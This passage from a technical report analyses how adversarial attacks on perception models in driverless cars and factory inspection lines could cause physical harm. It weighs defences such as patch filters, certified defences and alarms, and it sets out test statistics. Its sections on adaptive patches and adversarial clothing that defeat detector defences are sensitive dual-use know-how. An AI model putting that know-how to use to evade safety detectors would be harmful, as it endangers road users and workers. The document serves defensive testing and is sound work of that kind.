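An attack that hides a pedestrian from a camera does no harm if the LiDAR still detects the pedestrian and the car stops. To estimate an attack's physical consequences, a tester has to trace the wrong output through each later step and check what could still prevent harm.

### What could still stop the error

In a vehicle, another sensor may contradict the false reading, the planner may already be slowing the car for a crossing, or a driver may take over. In a factory, a later inspection may catch the defective part, or the part may not fit during assembly. Some machines also have mechanical limits, such as a stop that keeps two rollers from closing past a fixed gap whatever the controller commands.

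If e is the probability of a wrong output that lasts long enough to matter, the probability of harm is

P(harm) = e · f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ,

where fᵢ is the probability that barrier i fails, given the wrong output and the failure of every earlier barrier. Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian on 10% of approaches. The second sensor also misses the pedestrian in 20% of those cases, the planner keeps its speed in half of what remains, and the driver reacts too late in 30% of the rest. The car then hits the pedestrian on 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3% of approaches.

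Testers often measure each barrier separately, which can make the system look safer than it is. If the attack works best against low sun, the sun may also dazzle the driver. If the driver then reacts too late 90% of the time, the probability of harm triples to 0.9%. An attacker can choose the place and time, so testers should measure each barrier under the conditions that suit the attack.

### A pedestrian detected one second late

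A barrier also has to act in time. At 50 km/h, a car travels 13.9 m every second. Its braking distance is

d = v² / (2a),

where v is the speed and a the deceleration. At 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, d is 13.8 m. A detection one second late therefore costs about as much road as the whole stop. A car that would have stopped just short of a pedestrian instead reaches the pedestrian at nearly 50 km/h.

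Most detections leave some margin for delay. Suppose the car normally detects a pedestrian 30 m ahead and needs half a second to process the detection and apply the brakes. The table shows what happens if an attack delays the detection, on a dry road and on a wet one where the car can brake at only 4 m/s².

| Delay | Road left when braking starts | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 m | Stops 9.3 m short | Hits at 10 km/h |
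| 0.5 s | 16.1 m | Stops 2.3 m short | Hits at 29 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 9.2 m | Hits at 29 km/h | Hits at 39 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 2.2 m | Hits at 46 km/h | Hits at 48 km/h |

On the dry road, the car can start braking up to 0.67 seconds late, or 20 frames at 30 frames per second, without hitting the pedestrian. An attack that hides the pedestrian for 10 frames therefore does no harm, but one that lasts 30 frames causes a collision. On the wet road, the car is going too fast to stop in time even without an attack, so a tester would be wrong to blame the attack for every collision there.

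A supervising driver may not help much here. If the driver expects the car to brake 23.1 m from the pedestrian, notices that it hasn't, and takes 1.5 seconds to press the brake pedal, the car has 2.2 m left to stop and hits the pedestrian at 46 km/h. The driver is more likely to prevent harm from errors that become obvious earlier, such as a slow drift out of the lane.

If the car were approaching a stop sign instead of a pedestrian, a one-second delay on the dry road would carry it 4.6 m past the line. Testers should report this overshoot separately from the estimated chance of a collision, because that chance depends on crossing traffic at the particular junction.

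### Braking for an obstacle that isn't there

A car that brakes for a phantom obstacle has nothing in front of it to hit, so most of the danger comes from behind. Let Δv be the speed the car loses and t the reaction time of the driver behind. If that driver then brakes equally hard, the gap between the cars shrinks by

Δv · t,

because the second car spends t seconds longer at the higher speed.

If the first car brakes to a stop from 50 km/h and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 20.8 m. A driver following two seconds behind has a gap of 27.8 m and stops in time, but one following a second behind has only 13.9 m and hits the first car. If the first car brakes at 7 m/s² and the second at only 5 m/s², the second needs another 5.5 m.

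A brief slowdown is much less dangerous. If a car on a motorway loses 20 mph (8.9 m/s) and then holds its new speed, the gap to the car behind shrinks by 13.4 m during the same reaction time. At 70 mph, a driver one second behind starts with a gap of about 31 m. The slowdown would still cause a crash if the driver behind was tailgating or looking at a phone.

A driver can cut short braking caused by a false obstacle by pressing the accelerator. A driverless car may stay stopped until the false obstacle disappears, which exposes it to approaching traffic and leaves its passengers stuck. Tests with false obstacles should therefore record the peak deceleration, the total loss of speed and the time until the car moves again.

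### A million inspected parts

A hypothetical production line makes a million parts, of which 0.5%, or 5,000, are defective. If the inspection model catches 99% of them, 50 escape. If an attack lowers the catch rate to 60%, 2,000 escape.

A functional test before assembly that catches 90% of those escapes would leave 5 defective parts in the normal case and 200 under attack. This holds only if the test measures something the attack didn't affect. A second camera station with the same model might accept nearly all the parts the first one accepted.

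Without the functional test, all 2,000 parts go into finished products. If each product contains 20 parts of this type, about 4% of products have at least one defective part, compared with 0.1% normally. Some of the defective products fail during assembly, when a repair is fairly cheap. Others fail in use, perhaps months later, and the factory then has to find out which products to recall.

The size of the recall depends more on the factory's records than on the number of escapes. If nobody can tell where the 2,000 parts went, the recall covers all 49,000 or so products. On a line that makes 10,000 parts per shift, a problem with the camera or lamps might affect only about 500 products if staff run known defective parts past the camera every shift and each product can be traced to its shift. These measures wouldn't limit the recall if the supplier had marked the defective parts, because the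 check can't detect that.

False rejects cause a different kind of loss. The line makes 995,000 sound parts, so if the false reject rate rises from 1% to 5%, it rejects 39,800 more of them. Rechecking these by hand at 30 seconds each would take about 330 hours, and any that aren't rechecked become scrap.

The extra rejects can also stop the line. Suppose the line stops automatically whenever it rejects more than 10 parts in a batch of 200. It normally rejects about three per batch, so it almost never stops. With 5% false rejects, it rejects about 11 per batch and stops in roughly half of all batches, although the parts are no worse than before.

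An engineer might accept more false rejects to restore the catch rate. If a stricter threshold raised the catch rate from 60% back to 99% and false rejects from 1% to 5%, the line would discard about 20 more sound parts for each additional defective part it caught. That is worthwhile for a brake component but probably not for a decorative cap.

Automatic adjustment can do more damage than either error, because it creates new defects. Suppose a mill rolls sheets to 2.00 mm, with a tolerance of 0.04 mm, and a thickness gauge begins to read 0.05 mm too high. After each sheet, the controller corrects half of the measured deviation. The true thickness falls to 1.975 mm, then 1.963 mm, and after the third correction to 1.956 mm, which is out of tolerance. Every later sheet is too thin, while the gauge reading returns to 2.00 mm. A mechanical stop on the rollers would help only if it prevented a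 thickness below 1.96 mm. A single false reading would do much less harm, since later correct readings would bring the rollers back.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malware aimed at the uranium enrichment centrifuges in Iran's plant at Natanz, is the clearest malicious case of false readings hiding physical damage. It existed in two versions that attacked different equipment. It didn't fool a machine-learning model, and its makers needed access to the plant's controllers, so we can infer little from it about how easily a printed pattern or a laser could cause similar damage.

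In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) reconstructed both versions of Stuxnet from the malware's code and information about the plant. The earlier version closed valves so that gas pressure built up in the centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and then replayed them in a loop, so the operators and the alarm software received normal readings. Separate pressure controllers should still have opened exhaust valves to release the gas. Langner infers, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet changed their calibration so that they treated any pressure as normal.

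The attackers worked through the same chain of physical consequences as a defender would, and defeated the operators, the alarms and the exhaust valves in turn. Langner thinks they also limited the damage on purpose. Destroying hundreds of centrifuges at once would have led engineers to the cause, whereas extra stress would make the rotors break early, when no attack was running.

The later version commanded the rotors to speed up from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute during a 15-minute attack. About a month later, it commanded them to slow to 120 before returning them to normal speed. Langner found that this version did not replay recorded readings, though many accounts say it did. It suspended the normal control program, so the speed values in the controller's memory stopped updating, and any screen that displayed them would have shown the speed before the attack.

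Physical limits may have reduced Stuxnet's effect. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) calculated that the motors accelerated too slowly to reach the commanded maximum speed within 15 minutes. The rotors might still have broken at a lower speed, where they vibrate strongly. The plant's safety systems could also have emptied the gas from failing centrifuges, and the later version of Stuxnet was not designed to block this.

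The extent of the damage Stuxnet did remains uncertain. Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Officials told them that up to 10% could fail in an ordinary year, or about 220 in three months. The losses were therefore unusually high, but poor manufacturing could explain some of them. Albright and colleagues found no confirmation that the plant used the motor equipment Stuxnet targeted and called their assessment preliminary. Iran's president acknowledged that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

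*More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Langner's estimate that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. An attacker who didn't mind being discovered could presumably do comparable damage for much less.

### Malicious acts against driverless cars

The closest recent case on public roads involved real objects. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that a man in Denver repeatedly pulled in front of Waymo's driverless taxis, set traffic cones around them and threw eggs at them. The cars stayed put because their software treats cones as marking a closed area. Stumpf counts about 30 incidents since the service began there in September 2026 (*Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). Waymo had to take the cars out of service for cleaning and put its costs at roughly $2,000. Prosecutors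 doubted that the man had committed a crime because they saw no damage.

The cones were real and the cars apparently recognised them, so this was not an adversarial example, and a more robust detector would have made no difference. For the passengers and the traffic behind, however, the result is the same as in a successful appearing attack.

People can also stop a car by standing next to it. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a man in San Francisco who punched the windows of a Waymo for six minutes with three passengers inside. Waymo's support staff told the passengers to stay inside, and the car did not drive away until he stepped back. A false obstacle that kept a car stationary could leave passengers equally exposed to attack.

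Tangermann also mentions protesters who immobilised Waymos by blocking their cameras with cones. This was deliberate interference, but it blocked the cameras' view without producing false readings. A brief search of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no confirmed malicious use of an adversarial patch or a spoofed LiDAR echo against a vehicle on a public road. The search could have missed cases, and such an attack might never be reported as one.

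### Braking faults without an attacker

Ordinary faults have made vehicles brake unexpectedly, as a phantom obstacle would. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has investigated several vehicle models for such braking and treats these cases as possible defects.

| Vehicles | Number investigated | Crashes | Injury incidents | Result or stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y, 2021–22 | 695,000 | 0 | 0 | Closed in June 2026 without action |
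| Zoox automated vehicles | 258 | 4 | 3 | Closed in March 2025 after a recall |
| Honda CR-V, 2017–22, and Accord, 2018–22 | Almost 3 million | 47 | 93 | Upgraded to a fuller investigation in 2024 |
| Honda Insight, 2019–22, and Passport, 2019–23 | 295,125 | 3 | 3 | Upgraded to a fuller investigation |

Tesla drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at motorway speed, often on sunny roads with shadows, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). Most pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA concluded that the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision, which is consistent with the 13.4 m calculated above. Some of the data also coincided with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Dropping radar may have removed a check on false detections, though the timing doesn't prove it.

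NHTSA received 45 complaints in 2024 but only three in the first half of 2026. It closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, and stated that the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

Zoox had far fewer vehicles but worse results. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) reports that the cars' hard braking contributed to four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists. In its recall notice, NHTSA (2025) gives the example of a motorcyclist approaching quickly from behind, which could make the car brake hard. The software apparently anticipated a collision and braked, which made one more likely. Zoox had corrected the software across the fleet by November 2024.

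The CR-V and Accord investigation covers almost 3 million vehicles, according to Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*. The table shows reported crashes and injuries that NHTSA said may relate to the alleged defect. Injury reports outnumber crash reports, perhaps because sudden braking can hurt people inside the car without a collision.

These figures are a poor basis for comparing manufacturers. At least three of the Zoox collisions reached NHTSA through mandatory crash reports, while many of the other cases began as complaints from drivers. Complaints about Tesla also rose around the time of recalls and press coverage, so the counts partly reflect public attention.

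Accidental failures can also resemble hiding attacks. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, in poor visibility. The system allegedly failed to detect its own degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. A driver who gets no warning has less time to take over, which affects the earlier calculation.

### What laboratory demonstrations add

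Researchers have shown that several deceptions are possible, but few tests reached a physical outcome. In one that did, a small automated vehicle hit an inflatable car after a LiDAR attack. When UC Irvine (2025) announced its researchers' tests of traffic-sign attacks on production cars, it said such attacks could cause emergency braking and speeding. The tests recorded what the cars displayed, so those consequences remain a prediction.

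The evidence on AI inspection is mostly digital, so it can't show whether anyone has attacked a working line, or how much scrap or downtime an attack would cause. In *Evaluating the Impact of Cyberattacks on AI-Based Machine Vision Systems*, altered images of screws and nuts skewed the heat maps of the areas that influenced the classifier. This skew is a possible clue to an attack, but a factory could find it after a failure only if it had saved the images and examined them this way.

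### Why an attack could pass as a fault

A car's log may record the same detected obstacle and brake application whether the car braked for a spoofed obstacle or a shadow. A laser used for spoofing leaves no mark, and an attacker can remove a poster. Many Honda owners said that dealers could not reproduce the unexpected braking or called it normal. A mechanic who finds nothing wrong with a car has little reason to suspect that something beside the road caused it to brake.

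A large number of ordinary faults makes an attack harder to detect. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 unexplained braking events a month across 10,000 places, and an attacker causes five more. The monthly total typically varies by about 30 by chance, so five extra events would not be noticeable in it. But they would stand out if they all happened at one place where the fleet expects 0.1 events a month. If ordinary events were spread evenly and at random, the chance of five occurring at any one of the 10,000 places would be less than one in 1,000 per month.

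A cluster at one location doesn't prove an attack, because a bridge that casts a sharp shadow would also produce one. Investigators would have to visit the place at the same time of day and compare any raw sensor data the car saved with what is physically there.

A factory can do the equivalent by grouping escapes by supplier, batch, shift and camera. Suppose 100 suppliers each normally account for two escapes a month, and one supplier's count rises to 12. The monthly total rises only from 200 to 210, but the change at that supplier is hard to attribute to chance. A bad batch of steel could still explain it, so the factory would need to examine the parts for a mark or treatment before accusing anyone.

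## Choosing defences

A defence either makes a wrong output less likely or stops a wrong output from causing harm. Developers can work on the model's training, input or output, or on machinery that doesn't depend on the model. Some measures, such as random pulse timing in a LiDAR or checks on training data, protect against only one route of attack. This section concentrates on measures that apply more widely.

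### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training looks for the model parameters θ that minimise

E[ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ],

where E is the average over the training examples. At each step, the program first attacks the current model by searching for the change δ, within the limit ε, that raises the loss L the most. It then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered example. An attack of ten gradient steps adds ten passes through the network to each ordinary one, so training takes roughly eleven times as long. The finished model runs as fast as before.

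Patches make this search much harder because they can appear anywhere in an image. A 20-by-20-pixel patch can occupy 11,881 positions in a 128-by-128-pixel image. *IPG* (2025), a paper on training object detectors against patches, calls it impractical to generate a new patch at every training step.

Many developers train on images with faint changes throughout, which may not protect against a bold pattern. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a person detector trained this way. Its average precision was 93.7% on simulated people in randomly patterned clothes, but 6.0% when the pattern was adversarial. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on unaltered data, by about 13 percentage points in the chemical-plant study described earlier.

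### Filtering or masking the input

A filter finds the part of an image that might be a patch, then blurs, covers or repaints it before the image reaches the model. Some filters search for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and others use a second network trained to find patches.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine filters on 11 detectors and 13 attacks. Under attack and without a defence, the detectors' average precision in detecting people was 30.7%. The best filter, NutNet, raised it to 76.5% and took 71 milliseconds per image, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels about 1 m. Another filter, PAD, did almost as well but took about 30 seconds per image, in which time the same car would travel more than 400 m.

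The filter that located patches most accurately did not protect the detector best. Testers should therefore measure whether the system still detects the pedestrian or sign, not whether the filter found the patch. In physical tests, the filters did worst when the camera was within 30° of facing the patch head-on, which is roughly how an approaching car sees a sign. Real signs have sharp edges and strong contrast, so a filter may damage the image of the sign it is meant to protect.

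### Why a defence needs an adaptive attack

An attacker who knows about a defence can run it while searching for deceptive patterns and keep only those that still work after filtering.

A defence can look more effective than it is if it is tested only against patches designed for the undefended detector. Feature norm clipping (FNC), for example, limits the strength of signals inside the network, because patches tend to produce unusually strong ones. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that with patches of the usual size, the defended detector's average precision was at least 53.0%, even against adaptive patches, which are designed with knowledge of FNC, compared with 37.3% for the undefended detector. When they made the patches 1.5 times as wide and high, FNC still kept average precision above 60% against patches designed for the undefended detector, but its benefit disappeared against adaptive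 patches.

The team then printed one shirt and one pair of trousers with a pattern optimised against several defended detectors at once. Two people wore the clothes and turned in front of a camera. The undefended detector missed them in 96.1% of images, and each of nine defended versions, which included adversarial training, input filters and FNC, missed them in more than 64.8%. The test was small, with only two wearers. The clothes also cover far more of a person than the patches most of these defences were built for, although an attacker could use a larger pattern too.

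Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks substantially bypassed existing defences, although complex models and those with random components held up better. An adaptive test should attack the complete system, including the filter, and try patterns larger than the system's designers assumed. It should also report the result of an ordinary attack and count whichever result is worse for the defence.

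### A certified patch defence, step by step

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed, however much the attacker knows. PatchCleanser is the best-known example for adversarial patches. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied it to images of German traffic signs scaled to 128 by 128 pixels. They assumed the attacker would use one square patch of up to 20 by 20 pixels, or 2.4% of the image.

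The defence uses 36 square masks of 38 by 38 pixels, arranged in an overlapping grid so that at least one mask completely covers the patch wherever it is. It then works as follows:

1. Cover the image with each mask in turn and record the classifier's 36 labels.
2. If all 36 agree, return that label.
3. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority label and add every other mask to it in turn. If the label never changes, return it.
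4. If no minority label survives, return the majority label.

To certify a clean image, the developer checks that the classifier labels it correctly under each mask alone and each pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. Suppose an image passes, and someone then adds a patch. One mask, A, hides the whole patch, so the patched and clean images are identical when A is applied to both. The classifier therefore labels the patched image correctly under A, with or without a second mask.

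The defence returns the correct label in every case. If all 36 labels agree, they must all be correct. If they disagree, step 3 rejects any wrong minority label, because the classifier switches to the correct label when A is added. A correct minority label does not change when A is added.

If a clean image passes all 666 checks, the defended classifier is guaranteed to label it correctly even with a square patch of up to 20 by 20 pixels placed anywhere on it, whatever the patch contains, as long as no pixel outside the patch changes. The guarantee doesn't cover images that fail any of the checks, a larger patch, two separate stickers, or light that changes the whole sign. It also assumes that another part of the system has found and cropped the sign.

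Saxena and colleagues could certify only 4.8% of 2,000 test images with an ordinary classifier, because a mask over the middle of a sign hides the digits that distinguish 30 from 80. When they trained the classifier on images covered by pairs of masks, the certified share rose to 60.0%. They trained each version once.

The table gives recent results for defences that return a corrected label. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly and certifies. ImageNet is a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. The sign results come from Saxena and colleagues. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the ImageNet results for PatchCleanser and CertMask. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports those for MRCert and PatchCURE, a more efficient relative of PatchCleanser.

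| Defence | Images | Patch size | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, ordinary training | Traffic signs | 2.4% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| PatchCleanser, trained on masked images | Traffic signs | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE | ImageNet | 2% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | ImageNet | 2% | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| CertMask | ImageNet | 2% | 84.5% | 75.5% |

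CertMask's 75.5% is higher than PatchCleanser's figure, but it is not yet a guarantee in the same sense. CertMask uses one round of masks, placed so that, say, six of them hide any patch. If the classifier's labels for the masked images disagree, CertMask returns the label with exactly six votes, or the majority label if none has exactly six. Lyu and colleagues prove that the masks hide the patch, but their theorems don't cover this voting rule. If the classifier is also correct under just one mask that doesn't hide the patch, the correct label gets seven votes, and CertMask returns the majority label, which may be wrong.

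A car also can't use the certificate to check images it captures on the road. Zhou and colleagues proved that defences such as PatchCleanser can never certify an image that already carries a patch capable of fooling the undefended model. The defence may still return the correct label, but the car can't confirm it. To overcome this, MRCert adds as many as four masks, and it certified 24.8% of such images in a test with 2% patches. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds each, which is too slow for a moving car.

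Patch size is the most serious limit on certified defences for road signs. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) found that certified accuracy fell almost linearly as the assumed patch grew. The stop-sign attack by Zhao and colleagues covered 20% to 25% of the sign, so a certificate for patches covering 2.4% of the image doesn't guarantee protection against it.

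### Detectors of manipulated input

A detector flags manipulated input but does not correct the label. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) describes a detector that makes several copies of an image with small changes, such as a flip or some blur. An adversarial example often depends on exact pixel values, so its label may change more between copies than an ordinary image's would. The detector sorted images into one clean and five attacked categories with 90.7% accuracy, but *AEGIS* lists physical and adaptive attacks as remaining risks. Running the classifier on every copy also takes time.

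Some detectors can certify an image, which guarantees that any patch within a size limit that causes a wrong label also triggers an alarm. HiCert, presented by Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, masks one part of the image at a time and raises an alarm if any masked copy gets a different label or a low-confidence one. With a 2% patch and a confidence threshold of 0.8, HiCert certified 91.7% of traffic-sign images, compared with 74.3% for a simpler rule that only checks for label disagreement.

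That certificate guarantees an alarm under attack but does not rule out false alarms. A detector that raised an alarm for every image would get the highest possible certified score but be useless on a road.

### Consistency checks and independent safety functions

Consistency checks compare the model's output with earlier frames, a map or the laws of physics. For example, when a car's distance from a real sign falls from 40 m to 20 m, the sign's width in the image should double. A picture of a sign on the back of a van ahead stays about the same size, so the car can reject it. A poster of a sign at the roadside grows just as a real sign would, so it passes this check.

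A map works best against attacks that hide signs. If it lists a stop sign that the camera doesn't detect, the car can slow down anyway. It is less useful against a false sign, because a sign missing from the map may be new or temporary. Maps also need constant updating, or cars will slow down for signs that have been removed. In a factory, residual tests and mass balances provide a similar check, but they can't detect an attacker who keeps all the readings consistent.

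Checks between sensors remain underdeveloped, and Khan and colleagues name them as a research gap.

An independent safety function works without the attacked model. For example, a radar-based emergency brake and a map-based speed rule don't need the camera to recognise a stop sign. Suppose a car misses the sign at 50 km/h and another car crosses 15 m ahead. An emergency brake that reacts in 0.2 seconds and slows the car at 7 m/s² would still leave it moving at about 17 km/h on impact. If the map-based rule had already slowed the car to 30 km/h, the brake would stop it within 7 m.

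Factory equivalents of a car's radar brake include a mechanical stop on the rollers and a functional test of the finished part. These safeguards add equipment, maintenance and errors of their own, and each prevents only the harm it can measure. For example, the radar brake may prevent a collision, but it won't make the car stop at a stop line.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a fleet passes a million genuine signs a day and its detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them. That is 1,000 false alarms. If the fleet also meets ten altered signs and the detector catches 90% of them, the share of alarms caused by an attack is

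9 / (9 + 1,000) = 0.9%.

More than 99 alarms in 100 are false, so the response has to be safe when nothing is wrong. Across the fleet, responding to alarms does more good than harm only if the response to a false alarm causes, on average, less than about 1/110 of the harm that the response to a true one prevents.

A detector's false-alarm rate depends on whether it is counted per frame or per sign. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of frames, a car records 60 frames on each approach, and the errors are independent, about 5.8% of genuine signs will trigger at least one alarm. Over a million approaches a day, that is 58,000 signs. Requiring three flagged frames would cut the number to about 33 on the same assumption, but a dirty or faded sign looks odd in every frame, so the real reduction would be smaller.

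Certified detectors have false-alarm rates far above 0.1%. Figures from Zhou and colleagues imply that the simpler rule raises a false alarm for about 24% of the traffic signs that the model classifies correctly, and HiCert for about 45%. On ImageNet, an older rule that requires a confident disagreement had a false-alarm rate as low as 0.2%, but at that setting it certified only 13.7% of images. Training on masked images might help because it makes a classifier less likely to change its answer when a mask hides the digits.

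For a car that passes 100 signs a day, a 0.1% false alarm rate means one false alarm every ten days. At 24%, the car would have 24 a day, and drivers would soon ignore them.

### What a car can do after an alarm

Slowing down is usually the best first response. Going from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the braking distance on a dry road from 13.8 m to 5.0 m. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap between the cars shrinks by 8.3 m, compared with 20.8 m for a full stop. An abrupt drop in speed is more dangerous on a motorway than near a junction. After slowing, the car still has to decide what a flagged sign means. If the sign is at a junction and could be a stop sign, the car can treat it as one and stop at the line, where other drivers expect cars to stop.

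Handing over to a person makes sense only if there is enough time. A driver who hasn't been watching the road might need eight seconds to understand the situation, and a car at 50 km/h covers 111 m in that time. An alarm 30 m before a stop line comes too late, so the car should slow down while it asks for help. A driverless car can send the image to remote staff, who would probably recognise an altered stop sign at once, but the car still needs a safe way to wait for their answer. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 false alarms a day would take staff a little over eight hours to review.

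Stopping gives the most time to resolve the doubt but has the worst consequences if the alarm is false. A car that stops in its lane faces the same dangers as one that brakes for a phantom obstacle, so it should pull over where there is room. An attacker may also want to trigger the fallback, since a poster that reliably sets off the alarm could stop every car on a street. A stopped car should therefore be able to move on carefully once other sensors or remote staff confirm that the road is clear.

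### What a line can do after an alarm

A factory can usually delay a decision about a part, which makes defences easier to choose. If a detector flags 1% of 10,000 parts in a shift, the line has to hold 100 of them. The held parts can't reach customers, but they take up storage space and may delay deliveries.

Staff could check 100 parts in 50 minutes at 30 seconds each. They should inspect the physical parts, because someone may have altered the images. People tire, though, and can miss a fine crack or a defect under paint. A second measurement by another method, such as X-ray, can find defects the camera can't. It is slower and more expensive, so many factories would use it only for flagged parts and a random sample of accepted ones. The random sample matters because a successful attack may not trigger a flag.

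Routine checks with known defective parts can reveal a problem even when no alarm has sounded. If the station accepts one of these parts, staff hold everything made since the last successful check. On a line that makes 10,000 parts in an eight-hour shift, that could be up to 1,250 parts with hourly checks, or up to 10,000 with one check per shift.

The number of reference parts also matters. Suppose tampering cuts the catch rate from 99% to 60%. One reference part would reveal the change only 40% of the time, while five would reveal it 92% of the time if the results were independent. Even without tampering, the station would accept at least one of the five in about 5% of checks, so staff should repeat a failed check before holding a whole batch.

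Using the same five parts every time weakens the test, because an insider could make the system recognise them. Staff should rotate the parts, vary the test times and record the anomaly scores. A score that drifts towards the threshold warns staff before the station accepts a defective part.

### Matching defences to the two attackers

Adding defences doesn't always increase protection. Pozdnyakov and colleagues cite earlier work that found many defence methods incompatible with one another. In their own tests, adversarial training was much less effective against one strong attack when combined with rounding. Testers should therefore attack the final combination rather than add up the benefits of each defence.

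The best first defence against the roadside attacker is a map check with a lower approach speed, because it works whatever pattern is on the sign. The steel plant should start with reference sheets and a second measurement, since the insider may control the images, the threshold or the gauge. Hardening the model can then reduce how often these measures are needed.

| Defence | Roadside attacker at a stop sign | Supplier or insider at the steel plant |
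|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Makes some patterns less effective; weak against patterns or light unlike those in training | Helps against altered image files; unproven against marked sheets |
| Input filtering | May remove a printed pattern; an adaptive one may get through | May erase a real scratch along with the mark |
| Certified patch defence | Covers one small sticker on images that pass the check, but not large patterns, several stickers or projected light | Poor fit, because a mask can hide a small defect and an insider can change every pixel |
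| Manipulation detector | Can prompt the car to slow down; needs a low false-alarm rate | Can send a sheet for a second measurement; fails if the insider can switch it off |
| Consistency checks | A map reveals a missing permanent sign, but not a missing temporary one | A second gauge can expose false thickness readings, but not a marked surface |
| Independent safety function | Emergency braking may prevent a collision, but not a missed stop | A test that doesn't use the surface image can catch hidden defects |
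| Routine reference parts | Not applicable | Reveal changes to the camera, lamps, model or threshold, but not a supplier's own marks |
| Training-data checks | Not needed, because this attacker can't reach the training data | Needed if the insider can alter stored images or labels |

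## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

A test team should decide what result would be good enough before it runs any tests. Otherwise, once it sees the results, it can drop night runs that went badly or count a late stop as a success.

### Acceptance criteria

An acceptance criterion specifies the hazardous action to prevent, the attacker, the operating conditions and the highest rate of hazardous actions the owner will tolerate. The table gives example criteria for the roadside attacker and a supplier to the steel plant.

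| Part | Car at a stop sign | Steel inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous action | The car crosses the stop line | The line accepts a defective sheet |
| Attacker | Can put printed material on or near one sign; can't touch the car | Can mark sheets and learns which ones come back |
| Operating conditions | 30 to 50 km/h, dry road, day and night | Production threshold, normal range of lighting and finish |
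| Tolerated rate | Under 5% of attacked approaches | Under 2% of marked defective sheets |
| Limit on false alarms | One needless stop per 1,000 genuine signs | 1% of sound sheets rejected |

The owner can calculate the tolerated rate from the harm they will accept. Suppose they will accept a collision on at most 1% of attacked approaches with crossing traffic, and the emergency brake fails to prevent a collision after 20% of missed stops. The car may then miss the stop on at most 5% of those approaches. This rate is per attack because nobody has a reliable figure for how often attackers will try.

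The criteria should also state what makes a run invalid, such as a driver braking early, so that the team can't discard runs because of their results.

### What zero successes prove

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

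(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With three runs, p is 1 − 0.37 = 63%. An attack that fails all three times, as most did on the production cars, could still succeed up to 63% of the time. To bring the limit below 5%, a tester needs 59 runs (ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, rounded up).

| Runs without a success | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
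| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 runs, 3/n is a good approximation. The confidence level describes the test rather than the car. If the attack's true success rate were 5% or more, a series of 59 runs would have no successful attacks less than 5% of the time.

A good system will often fail a test that allows no successful attacks in 59 runs. If the true success rate is 1%, at least one attack will succeed in 45% of such series. A tester can instead plan 93 runs and allow one success, which gives the same 5% limit and lets the same system pass 76% of the time. The tester has to choose the plan in advance, because a team that repeats the 59-run series until no attack succeeds has a 39% chance of passing within ten series, even if the true rate is 5%.

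The calculation also applies to the steel plant, where supporting a 2% limit on the escape rate requires inspecting 149 marked defective sheets without missing any. They have to be different sheets, because 149 passes of one sheet mostly measure how reliably the line catches that sheet.

### Runs that aren't independent

Fifty-nine approaches to a printed pattern on one afternoon all involve the same print, sunlight, site and software. If the printed colours are slightly wrong, the attack may fail every time for that reason alone. The test then gives little evidence about whether the attack would work with a better print or on a cloudy day.

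A common approximation for the number of independent runs is

n_eff = n / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ),

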